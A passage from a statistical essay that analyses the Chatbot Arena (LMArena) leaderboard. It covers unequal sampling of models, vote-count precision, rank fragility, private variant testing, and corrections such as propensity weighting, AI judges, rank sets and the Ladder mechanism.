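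These figures are peaks from small samples. The script collected about 150 comparisons a day, so a rate of 34% means about 51 comparisons, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Choosing the highest day favours days when the rate was high by chance, and a company with more models has more days to choose from. Chance can't explain a tenfold gap, but the peaks probably exaggerate the usual difference.

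Vote counts that the leaderboard had published since January 2024 give a steadier measure of each provider's share of the data. OpenAI's models accounted for 20.4% and Google's for 19.2%. Together with Meta's and Anthropic's, they accounted for 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

| Licence | Models | Share of data | Average share per model |
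|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The table assumes that the audit's other 119 models were all proprietary. On that basis, the average proprietary model had 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source model. These gaps are much smaller than the gap between the daily peaks, and they arise partly because open models were withdrawn more often.

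LMArena disputed an earlier version of these figures, which gave open-source models 8.8% of the data. It said the calculation left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and that open models had 40.9% of the data. The two open categories in the revised audit add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers and mainly differ over which models to call open. Under either count, open models made up 51% of the models but had a smaller share of the data.

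### Why Arena favours some models

LMArena's *two year celebration* gives two reasons for uneven sampling. Showing the best models more often gives users better answers, and showing new models more often helps their scores settle quickly. The platform depends on volunteers, who might leave if they kept getting answers from weak models. Extra votes for the leaders also help rank them, because their scores are close together and take many votes to separate.

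Singh and colleagues object that the rates they saw did not match a December 2024 policy, which they read as a commitment to consistent sampling. Under the April 2026 version (Arena, 2026), a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with increases of unspecified size for new and leading models. Arena also promises that at least 20% of comparisons will be between two public models, so private variants could take part in up to 80%.

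### What fewer votes do to a score

If the Bradley-Terry formula is right, unequal traffic does not bias anyone's score. It changes only the standard error, which is about 347/√n for n votes against evenly matched opponents. A model with a tenth of the votes therefore has about 3.2 times (√10) the standard error.

Suppose one model has 30,000 votes and a 95% interval of about ±4 points, and another has 3,000 votes and an interval of about ±12 points. The standard error of the gap between them is 6.6 points, nearly all of it from the model with fewer votes. If the platform had divided the 33,000 votes equally, the standard error would have been 3.8 points. Giving more votes to a model that already has many adds little precision to its comparison with a model that has few.

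Unequal precision also makes models with few votes more likely to appear at the top or bottom of the table, even though each score is right on average. If twenty models are equally strong, but ten have 30,000 votes each and ten have 3,000, the scores of the second group vary about three times as much by chance. A model from that group therefore comes first about 97% of the time, and one comes last just as often.

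The effect is weaker when the models' true scores differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a model with few votes comes first about 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected with equal traffic.

### Votes and intervals in November 2026

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists vote counts for individual models. Comparing its lists from 22 and 29 November shows which models were still receiving votes.

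| Model | Rank on 29 November | Votes, 22 November | Votes, 29 November | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 4,262 | 4,255 | −7 | ±10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 27,193 | 28,856 | +1,663 | ±5 |
| Muse Wonder | 4 | 16,158 | 17,102 | +944 | ±6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 18,286 | 18,959 | +673 | ±6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 84,188 | 84,109 | −79 | ±3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 5,216 | 5,842 | +626 | ±8 |
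| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 27 | 6,658 | 7,378 | +720 | ±8 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, the model in first place, had apparently stopped receiving votes. Its count fell slightly, perhaps because Arena's filters removed some old votes. Three other models in the top ten also gained none, but each already had more than 45,000. Gemini 4 Carbon has 4,255, the fewest in the top ten, so any error due to chance in its score will remain unless Arena starts showing it again.

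Among the models in the table that were gaining votes, the largest gain was 2.7 times the smallest. Most of the traffic did not go where it would have improved precision most. Gemini 4 Argon gained more than twice as many votes as Claude Fable 5.2, although it already had about five times as many. At 626 votes a week, halving Fable 5.2's interval would take about 28 weeks.

The top model's score is even less precise on smaller leaderboards. On Arena's 2026 leaderboard for longer conversations, the first-place model had 605 votes and an interval of ±25, while the rest of the top ten had between 1,843 and 15,595 votes. On the French leaderboard of December 2025, Arena listed a Baidu model first with 179 votes, an interval of ±47 and a rank set of 1 to 38.

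These examples fit the prediction, but they do not prove that luck put the leaders there. New models tend to be better than old ones and have had less time to collect votes, so high-ranked models would often have few votes even if luck played no part. The last ten models in Arena's mid-November table for the main leaderboard have intervals of ±11 to ±16, but they are hundreds of points below the leaders because they are old and weak.

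Following new models over time is a better check. In the first week of September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.1 third with 1504 points and an interval of ±11, based on 2,906 votes. By 29 November it had 1502 points and 22,920 votes. Over about the same period, Muse Spark 1.2 went from 1499 points to 1493 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 1494 to 1498, according to Arena's list of 22 November. All three changes were well within the original intervals. They still matter for ranks because only 3 points separated sixth place from tenth at the end of November.

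### How few votes can decide first place

When two scores are almost equal, a few votes can determine their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how many votes must be removed from a ranking to change its leader. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm the change. The search is approximate, so removing a smaller set of votes might also change the leader.

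| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Professional men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On the text leaderboard, removing two votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top, and removing three changed which models were in the top five. In the two votes, the runner-up had lost to far weaker models, Vicuna-13B in 43rd place and another in 45th.

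The equation for the scores explains why such upsets matter most. Removing a loss leaves a model's actual wins unchanged but lowers its expected wins by p, the probability that it would have won that vote. The score then has to rise to restore the balance:

rise in score ≈ 173.7 × p / (sum of p(1 − p) over the model's votes)

For a model with 5,000 votes, mostly against equals, the sum is about 1,250. Removing a loss in a vote it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.13 points, and removing two such losses raises it by about a quarter of a point. The score's standard error is about 5 points, so the two versions of GPT-4 were too close to rank reliably from these data.

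The percentages in the table can also make a sound ranking look fragile. Suppose two models have 5,000 votes each and the leader is ahead by two standard errors, or about 14 points. Removing about 110 well-chosen votes, only 0.2% of a dataset of 57,477, would still reverse them. The share needed to undo such a lead shrinks as the dataset grows, because chance matters less in larger samples and smaller leads become convincing.

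Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged its 80 carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models and has far fewer votes, both of which tend to raise the percentage. Huang and colleagues are right that a small sample is not the only cause of the sensitivity on Arena, where the runner-up was in more comparisons than any other model. More votes make a score more precise but cannot separate two models that voters like equally.

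Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested other changes to an Arena dataset of the same size. Using a slightly different procedure, they changed which model ranked first by removing 5 votes, reversing 3 or adding 9. They then required the lower-ranked model to overtake the higher-ranked one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Across the study's datasets, meeting this stricter test took about 13 times as many changes on average.

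This sensitivity matters even if nobody tampers with votes. Arena's filters remove far more votes than this, so a small change to their settings could swap two nearly tied models. The rank sets show such ties, but headlines about which company is first usually leave them out.

### Prompts as training data

Traffic also gives developers information about what Arena's users ask. When a company runs its own model, Arena sends each prompt to the company's servers, so the company can collect every prompt its model answers. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model runs on another company's servers usually has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%. Votes are harder to get than prompts. For unreleased models, LMArena's policy offers developers the score and up to 20% of the votes.

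The audit's data shares understate the fraction of prompts the largest companies could see. The shares add up to 100%, so they count model appearances, but each prompt goes to two models. If pairs formed at random, OpenAI, with 20.4% of appearances, would have had a model in about 37% of comparisons (1 − 0.796²) and could have seen the same percentage of prompts.

Private variants increase this access. When Cohere went from one variant on Arena to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

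Old prompts are more useful if people keep asking the same things. Singh and colleagues checked 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, with a peak of 26.5% in March. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word, or 9% counting prompts with nearly the same meaning.

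The true share of prompts that reappeared was probably higher, because Cohere saw only the prompts sent to its own models. Still, more than 90% of December's prompts did not reappear in this sample, so memorising answers would not help a developer much. Arena's filter also limits the benefit by discarding votes on the most repeated prompts.

A model developer might learn more from the general mix of questions. Arena's users include many software developers, and the platform limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. The audit cites a count that found dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer in one released set of 33,000 conversations. A company that knows this mix can adjust its training data to match or write artificial examples in the same style, without training on any user prompts.

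### The fine-tuning experiment

To estimate how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Arena data made up none of the training examples for the first version, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual text, mathematics and code. Each version trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, and they did not tune the settings for any version.

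They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team selected from users' questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent gap to the Llama model | MMLU |
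|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

With 70% Arena data, the win rate was 112% higher than with none. The first 30% raised it by 19 percentage points, and the increase to 70% added another 7. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so chance can't explain the first increase, but the second is less certain. MMLU scores did not improve with either mix.

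LMArena objected that the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by GPT-4o, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation is across existing models, and it does not guarantee that training which raises a model's score on one will raise it equally on the other. For example, GPT-4o might reward a change in style more than human voters do.

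The experiment does show that examples from Arena can greatly improve a small model's answers to Arena-like questions, at least as rated by an AI judge. Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data. But large companies also have records of conversations from their own chatbots, so Arena's prompts may help their models less than they helped this small one.

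It is also unclear whether the model became better only at Arena's questions or at conversation in general. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model adapted to Arena without improving more broadly. However, MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model can become much better at explaining, formatting and following instructions without knowing more facts. Open-ended questions from people who do not use Arena would be a better test of overfitting.

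Entering the three versions on Arena would show how much of the 204-point gain remains when people vote on the answers. Any remaining gain would reflect the real preferences of Arena's voters but might not carry over to other work, as with the gain from choosing the best of several private variants.

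## Correcting scores for how pairs were chosen

Comparing some pairs more often than others makes some scores less precise and can also bias them. When the Bradley-Terry formula does not fit, the pairs that meet most often have the most influence on the scores. Weighting the votes can remove this bias, but the analyst must first decide what the scores should measure.

### Choosing a target

LMSYS and Sargent et al. both define their target scores so that every pair of models counts equally. A model's score then reflects how well it does against an opponent drawn at random from the list, whatever pairing rule the platform uses.

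Other targets can be just as reasonable. On a list with hundreds of old models, equal weights make results against obsolete opponents count as much as results against current rivals. Someone choosing between today's ten best models might prefer a target that covers only those ten. Statistical methods can't determine which target is right, but once a platform states its target, outsiders can check whether the scores estimate that target.

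### Weighting each vote

Inverse propensity weighting divides each vote by the probability that the platform would show that pair. Let mᵢⱼ be this probability for models i and j. The Bradley-Terry fit sets each model's actual wins equal to its expected wins, and with the weights this equation becomes

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / mᵢⱼ = Σⱼ (nᵢⱼ / mᵢⱼ) pᵢⱼ

As before, wᵢⱼ is the number of votes in which i beat j, nᵢⱼ is the number of votes between them, and pᵢⱼ is the probability from the formula. A pair that is twice as likely to appear collects about twice as many votes, but each vote has half the weight, so every pair has about the same total weight.

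Suppose a platform collects 10,000 votes on three models and rarely matches A with B.

| Pair | Pairing probability | Votes | Result | Weight per vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% | 1,000 | A wins 60% | 10 | 10,000 |
| A and C | 40% | 4,000 | A wins 60% | 2.5 | 10,000 |
| B and C | 50% | 5,000 | B wins 70% | 2 | 10,000 |

No set of scores can reproduce all three results. The two fits give the following scores, in points above or below the average.

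| Model | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +23 | +48 |
| B | +51 | +24 |
| C | −74 | −72 |

Without weights, B leads A by 28 points, although A beats both of its opponents. The fit compares A and B mainly through C, and B beats C more easily than A does. The standard error of the gap is about 6 points, so the wrong order looks well established. With weights, A leads by 24 points, and the standard error is about 8.

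If the Bradley-Terry formula were right, both fits would approach the same scores as votes accumulated, and the weights would only add noise.

### What the weights require

The platform has to record the probability of each pairing as it assigns the pair, because the probabilities change when it adds a model or favours new ones. If it didn't, an analyst can sometimes estimate them from the votes. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) tested this in a simulation and found almost the same standard error with estimated probabilities as with the true ones. But the simulated platform chose each model according to a fixed popularity, which is easy to estimate. A rule that depends on earlier results is much harder to reconstruct from outside the platform.

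Weighting also requires every pair in the target to have some chance of appearing. A model withdrawn in 2023 is never compared directly with one released in 2026, so there are no votes to weight, and the result for that pair can only be estimated from the rating formula. A platform that wants to avoid relying on the formula would have to limit its target to pairs of models that are active at the same time.

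For the correction to work, the choice of pair can depend on the prompt and past votes, but not on anything else that helps predict the next vote. Suppose a platform generated answers from many models and showed only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The pairing probabilities would then depend on the result, and dividing by a model's usual pairing probability would not correct for that.

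Sargent and colleagues also assume that the pairing probabilities eventually settle and that the mix of prompts stays fixed. Arena's prompts have changed considerably, so these weights cannot make old votes representative of current prompts.

### How small probabilities inflate the error

A rare pair has few votes, and weighting multiplies the noise in them. The table shows the three-model example as the platform matches A and B less often. The total stays at 10,000 votes, and the other two pairs share the rest in the same proportions as before.

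| Pairing probability of A and B | Votes | Weight per vote | Standard error of the weighted gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 8 points |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 24 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 74 points |

In the last row, changing one vote from B to A would widen A's lead by about 48 points.

Analysts often cap the largest weights to limit this noise, but capping brings back some of the bias. If weights in the original example were capped at 5, A and B would have the same score.

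Weighting therefore helps only if it removes more error than it adds. Xing's estimate of the misfit on Arena implied a shift of about 3 points for a model with 20 opponents. Suppose a score has that 3-point bias and a standard error of 5 points, which together give a typical error of about 5.8 points. If weighting removes the bias but raises the standard error to 7 points, the score becomes less accurate.

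### Adding an AI judge

Sargent and colleagues reduce the noise by combining human votes with an AI judge, a language model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The judge is cheap enough to compare answers to thousands of extra prompts, but its preferences differ from people's. For a single pair with a constant pairing probability, their estimate is

win rate = λ × (judge's average on extra prompts) + average of (human vote − λ × judge's prediction for the same answers)

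The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose λ is 1 and the judge predicts that model A would win 70% of comparisons on the extra prompts. On the 400 prompts that people voted on, it predicted 72%, but A won only 63% of the votes. The judge overrated A by 9 percentage points, and subtracting 9 points from 70% gives an estimate of 61%. This is lower than the 63% from votes alone because the judge predicted a lower win rate on the extra prompts than on the voted ones, which suggests that the voted prompts slightly favored A.

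For a whole leaderboard, the method adds the same correction to the Bradley-Terry equations and divides each human vote by its pairing probability. It chooses λ from the data, with a value near 1 for a perfect judge and near 0 for a useless one, so with enough data a bad judge should not make the estimates worse.

### Coverage under four pairing rules

Sargent and colleagues tested the method on ten models' answers to about 64,000 prompts. The dataset had no human votes, so they simulated votes with another AI model trained to score answers. Each run used 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 extra prompts for the judge, which averaged the scores of ten AI systems.

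They compared four pairing rules, each of which picked a pair completely at random 10% of the time. For the other 90%, the rules worked as follows:

- The greedy rule picked a pair from the five models with the highest current scores.
- The uncertainty rule favoured pairs with similar scores.
- The Arena 2024 rule was the active sampling formula from LMSYS's founding paper, in a slightly simplified form.
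- The Arena 2025 rule gave each model in the top 30% three times the weight of any other model.

A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value in 90% of runs. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs in which the interval contained the true gap between two models, for the pair with the lowest percentage out of all 45. The true gaps came from a fit to every pair on every prompt.

| Pairing rule | Votes, unweighted | Votes, weighted | Votes and judge, unweighted | Votes and judge, weighted |
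|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Uncertainty | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena 2024 | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Arena 2025 | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

The weighted figures of 87% or 88% are not concerning, because even if all 45 intervals had exactly 90% coverage, the lowest of 45 simulated figures would typically be about 88%. Intervals from the judge alone had 0% coverage under every rule because they were centred on the judge's preferences instead of the voters'.

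Under the Arena 2024 rule, the unweighted intervals were as reliable as the weighted ones, because the rule strongly favours pairs with few votes and so spread votes almost evenly across pairs. In the rule's simplified form, a pair's long-run number of votes is proportional to the fifth root of p(1 − p), where p is one model's win rate against the other. A pair where one model wins 90% of the time therefore gets about 82% as many votes as an evenly matched pair, and the random pairings narrow the difference further. So votes collected under an adaptive pairing rule do not always need weighting, even when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong.

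Arena may still need weights despite this result, because the platform apparently did not use the 2024 rule and gives leading models extra traffic. Under the Arena 2025 rule, which imitates that practice, a pair of top models appeared about seven times as often as a pair of weaker ones, and unweighted coverage fell to 72% for the worst gap. The drop on the real leaderboard would depend on how badly the formula fits there.

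### How much the judge helps

Under the greedy rule, adding the judge to the weighted votes cut the average squared error of the scores by 36%, about as much as collecting 56% more votes would. The average confidence interval narrowed from 59 points to 48. The fit recovered the exact order of all ten models in 36% of runs, compared with 29% without the judge.

Sargent and colleagues also measured how often 10,000 votes were enough to establish which model was best. The success rate was 38% with random pairing and 52% when the platform concentrated on models that might still be first. Adding the judge raised it to 74%. The gains could be smaller with real voters, since the judge and the simulated voters were both AI systems and may have agreed with each other more than a judge would agree with people.

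A platform could use the extra precision to save money by showing expensive models less often. In a simulation with four models priced like models on Arena's list in September 2026, a perfect judge cut costs by 53% without loss of precision. A judge halfway between perfect and poor saved 14%, and a poor judge saved almost nothing.

The judge cannot replace voters entirely. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of showing a pair to people falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the total number of votes. The proof assumes that the prompt does not affect the win rate and that neither model always wins.

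For example, suppose the probability of showing the pair is one over the square root of the number of votes cast so far on the whole platform. After a million votes, the pair has about 2,000. Halving the error in its win rate takes four times as many votes on the pair, and therefore 16 times as many overall. With a fixed probability, it would take only four times as many overall. A platform can therefore show a pair less often over time, but it should keep the probability above some minimum.

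### Sharing information between tasks

Data are most often thin on leaderboards for single categories, such as mathematics. A separate Bradley-Terry fit for each category uses none of the models' results from other categories. A low-rank estimator assumes that a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or writing style, explain the scores in all categories. With 30 models, 10 categories and three abilities, it estimates roughly 110 numbers instead of about 300.

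Li and colleagues tested this on 81,150 Arena votes. They repeatedly drew a fifth of the votes and estimated how well Gemini 2.5 Pro did in mathematics, using separate fits and two low-rank estimators. One low-rank estimator used inverse propensity weights, and the other used the weights that minimize error if the statistical model is correct.

| Method | Typical variation in Gemini's mathematics score | Typical variation in its estimated win rate against Claude Opus 4 |
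|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each category | 35 points | 5.5 percentage points |
| Low-rank, inverse propensity weights | 62 points | 11.5 percentage points |
| Low-rank, most efficient weights | 26 points | 4.7 percentage points |

The version with inverse propensity weights did worse than the separate fits. Those weights are only part of the reason, because this version also gives extra weight to lopsided matchups. A vote on a matchup that one model wins 90% of the time counts 2.8 times as much as a vote on an even one. If a lopsided matchup is also rare, the two weights multiply and a few votes can dominate the estimate.

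Even without that complication, weighting is at a disadvantage when data are thin, because it relies only on the few votes for each rare comparison, while a low-rank fit also uses related results. A model's votes on programming can improve the estimate of its mathematics score if the same abilities matter for both. But the low-rank fit requires a stronger assumption, that shared abilities explain the scores across categories. If a model is unusually good at mathematics in a way those abilities do not capture, the fit pulls its mathematics score towards the usual pattern. The low-rank fit also assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula holds within each category.

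The advantage of sharing disappears as votes accumulate. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun's *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) used the same Arena data to measure the fraction of each category's top five models that a fit got wrong.

| Votes used | Low-rank fit | Separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 58% | 65% |
| 8,115 | 36% | 43% |
| 16,230 | 29% | 33% |
| 40,575 | 22% | 20% |

The comparison somewhat favours the separate fits, because the "correct" top five came from separate fits to all the votes. But with enough votes, any low-rank error that more data cannot remove must outweigh the gain in precision.

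### Scores without the Bradley-Terry formula

Frauen and colleagues drop the formula. Their nonparametric method trains a machine learning model to predict the result for each pair and prompt, then corrects its predictions with weighted votes, much as Sargent and colleagues correct an AI judge. The method can estimate any score calculated from the true preference probabilities, such as an AI model's average win rate against all the others. Another such score is the share of time users would spend with a model if they kept switching to models they prefer.

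In a simulation with 1,000 prompts, 95% intervals for the average win rates contained the true values in 94% of runs with the correction, but in only 17% without it. For scores on a Bradley-Terry-like scale, coverage with the correction was 85% to 90%, still below the intended 95%.

In their simulations, an estimator that relied on the formula was the most accurate while the formula held, but the nonparametric estimator did better once preferences departed from it. The nonparametric estimator also divides by pairing probabilities, so rare pairs can get extreme weights here too, and Frauen and colleagues recommend capping them. For Arena's main leaderboard, where the measured misfit is small, a weighted Bradley-Terry fit is the simpler choice. A low-rank fit is more useful for categories with few votes.

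### Which ranks the data support

Every one of these estimators gives scores with errors, and even small errors can change ranks. Sargent and colleagues build each rank set from the gaps between models. They calculate an interval for every gap and make the intervals wide enough that all of them are right at once with the chosen probability. If the interval for a gap excludes zero, the data establish which model is better. On a list of K models,

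best possible rank = 1 + number of models shown to be better

worst possible rank = K − number of models shown to be worse

Arena derives its rank spreads from the intervals around individual scores, a simpler method that can give different answers. Suppose two models each have a 95% interval of ±10 points, with independent errors. Their intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 20 points apart, though a gap of 14 points would be enough for a single comparison chosen in advance. But in a list of ten such models, any of the 45 gaps could be large by chance. Being 95% sure that every stated order is correct requires gaps of about 23 points, and larger ones for longer lists.

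*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) defines two kinds of rank set for rankings that vary with the prompt. One is for readers interested in a single model, and the other is for readers who want the whole table to be right, which requires more protection against chance. In both cases, a model's set stays wide as long as many of its comparisons remain unresolved.

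On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the leader's rank set ran from 1 to 29, and the top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. The votes were not enough to establish that the leader belonged in the top ten. A better estimator would not have helped much, because adding an AI judge in the ten-model simulation narrowed the average rank set by only 10%.

### Checking the ranking every day

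The guarantee for these rank sets also covers only a single check, made at a time chosen in advance. But people look at a leaderboard every day, and each look is another chance for luck to produce a false lead. A company can wait to announce its result until its model appears to be clearly ahead.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured this effect for models that all answer the same test questions. They simulated six equally good models and recalculated the rank sets 200 times as results came in. The sets were supposed to have a 5% chance of error, but 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the method, wrongly ranked one model above another at least once.

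Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of ever making a false claim, no matter how often people check the results or when they stop. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do this for two models at a time by keeping running totals, with a threshold of 20 for a 5% risk of error. Each total is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and bets that one model is better than the other.

Ranking a whole list takes a higher threshold. In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) run such a test in both directions for each pair and let the platform choose pairs adaptively. Khosravi and Huo describe the method as dividing the 5% risk equally among the tests. Ten models need 90 tests, so each test must reach 90/0.05, or 1,800 units. With 427 models, each test would have to reach about 3.6 million.

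The number of votes needed grows much more slowly than the threshold, because successful bets multiply the gambler's money. Suppose A truly wins 55% of its votes against B. With ideal bets, the gambler typically reaches 20 units after about 600 votes, 1,800 after 1,500 and 3.6 million after 3,000. But Arena's 9.2 million votes average only about 100 per possible pair, so for most pairs, direct tests of this kind could establish only very one-sided results. Chaining results helps, since A must rank above C if tests show that A is better than B and B is better than C.

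### Results that were never published

Weighting cannot correct for entries that a company tested but never published. Correcting a published score would require knowing how likely the company was to publish each possible result. If the company always discards variants that score below its current model, those scores have zero probability of being published, and the public record contains none to give extra weight to.

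Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that their correction cannot remove bias when data are not missing at random. They suggest calculating a range of possible scores instead. For private variants, the range would depend on how many variants the company tested and how much those variants differed, which outsiders rarely know.

Weighting votes cannot correct for selective submission. Suppose one company tests a single model, while another tests 27 identical variants and publishes the one with the highest score. The two published models could have the same votes against the same opponents, with the same pairing probabilities. Any weighting of those votes would then give both models the same score, even though selection makes the second company's score too high on average.

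## Rules for entering, removing and reporting models

Outsiders can't tell from the published votes how many variants a company tried first, but the platform's operators know because they ran the tests. They can prevent some biases with rules about entry, withdrawal and publication. Each rule disadvantages developers or voters, or makes the scores less precise.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena for five changes: publish the score of every model tested, limit private variants, withdraw equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, return to the active sampling formula, and list every withdrawn model. Arena has adopted the proposal to list withdrawn models and part of the proposal to publish all scores.

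### Publishing every variant, or allowing fewer

If a company had to publish the scores of all 27 of its variants, the highest would still be too high on average, but readers could correct for this. They can't do so if they see only the best score. Suppose the 27 scores have a standard deviation of 11.8 points, each has a standard error of 6.3, and the best is 24 points above the average. Luck then accounts for about 29% of the variance (6.3²/11.8²), which reduces the best variant's estimated lead to about 17 points.

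Full publication would also let rivals track a company's progress from one version to the next. Arena says in its FAQ that AI companies privately try many versions anyway, and that code-named testing gives the public a say in which ones they keep. If companies had to publish the score of every failed version, they might stop testing on Arena, and voters would lose their early access. Singh and colleagues see "no reasonable scientific justification" for letting a few companies disclose results selectively. A compromise would be to publish the rejected versions' scores some months after the release, although the inflated score would stand until then.

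Arena already forbids retraction for public models. It says that once it starts testing a public model, it cannot pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. But the developer of an unreleased model can withdraw it at any point, and the results stay private.

Singh and colleagues suggest, for example, a limit of three variants per company at a time. With 3,000 votes each, the best of three identical variants scores about 5 points too high on average, compared with 13 for the best of 27. However, this wouldn't limit the total number of variants, because a company could test nine batches of three and use each batch to design the next. A limit per released model would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which variants belong to which release.

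A cap also has a drawback for users. If the standard deviation among a company's variants is 20 points, the best of three is truly about 22 points worse than the best of 27, so the company would release a model that voters like less.

### Scoring a released model only on fresh votes

Under this rule, the votes a company used to choose a variant would not count towards that variant's public score. The table compares expected scores under the two ways of scoring, relative to the company's average variant and again with 3,000 votes per variant.

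| What the company tests | Score on the votes used for choosing | Score on fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| One variant | 0 | 0 |
| 27 identical variants | +13 | 0 |
| 3 variants, true spread of 20 points | +18 | +16 |
| 27 variants, true spread of 20 points | +42 | +38 |

Fresh votes remove all 13 points in the second row, which came from luck, but only 4 of the 42 points in the last row. The other 38 reflect a real difference between the chosen variant and the average one, so new voters will notice it too. A company that could test only one variant gets no such gain, however its score is calculated. Reducing that advantage requires capping the number of variants a company can test or giving its rivals a way to test as many.

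Collecting 2,000 fresh votes under this rule would take roughly one to three weeks at the rates active models gained votes in late November 2026, though Arena can speed this up for new models. Companies would therefore have to announce their models without an Arena score or with one marked as unsettled. The platform would also lose the information in the old votes.

Arena labels such scores instead of discarding the old votes. In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 more votes after its release. This threshold was lenient, because the best of ten identical variants with 2,000 votes each would score about 12 points too high on average and get no label. The best of 27 would get the label, but its score would still be about 8 points too high when the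 label came off, because the old votes would be pooled with the 2,000 new ones.

### The Ladder mechanism

Machine learning competitions had a related problem before chatbot leaderboards existed. Entrants submit predictions for a hidden set of test questions, see their score, adjust and submit again, learning a little about the hidden answers from each score.

An entrant who knows none of the answers can still raise their score through repeated submissions. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and the entrant submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half will score slightly above 50% by luck. The entrant keeps those, reverses every answer in the others, and takes a majority vote over all 1,000 sets for each question. The combined entry gets roughly 65% of the test questions right, but would get only about 50% right on new questions.

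Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). If a new submission beats the entrant's best published score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old score again. Most of the 1,000 random entries would then produce no new information, so the entrant could not tell which ones to keep and which to reverse.

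Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the published best score stays close to the true performance of the entrant's best submission. For k submissions and n test questions, the error is at most on the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

In the attack on an ordinary leaderboard, the error grows in proportion to √(k/n). Here, by contrast, k appears only inside a logarithm, so even thousands of extra submissions add little to the error.

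The Ladder is less suited to live votes. Each variant on Arena gets new prompts and new voters, so there is no fixed set of hidden answers to uncover, and the majority-vote attack doesn't work. The highest score can still be inflated by luck, and the Ladder only partly reduces this error. With a step of 10 points and 27 identical variants, the average error would fall from about 13 points to about 9.

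The Ladder would also hide small differences from developers, who want to know which draft voters prefer even when the gap is 5 points. It makes more sense for benchmarks such as ArenaHard, where every submission answers the same prompts.

### Registering tests in advance

Medicine has more experience with unreported results. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the US drug regulator's files with what journals had published. The regulator judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive, and the drugs' effects looked about a third larger in them than in the full set.

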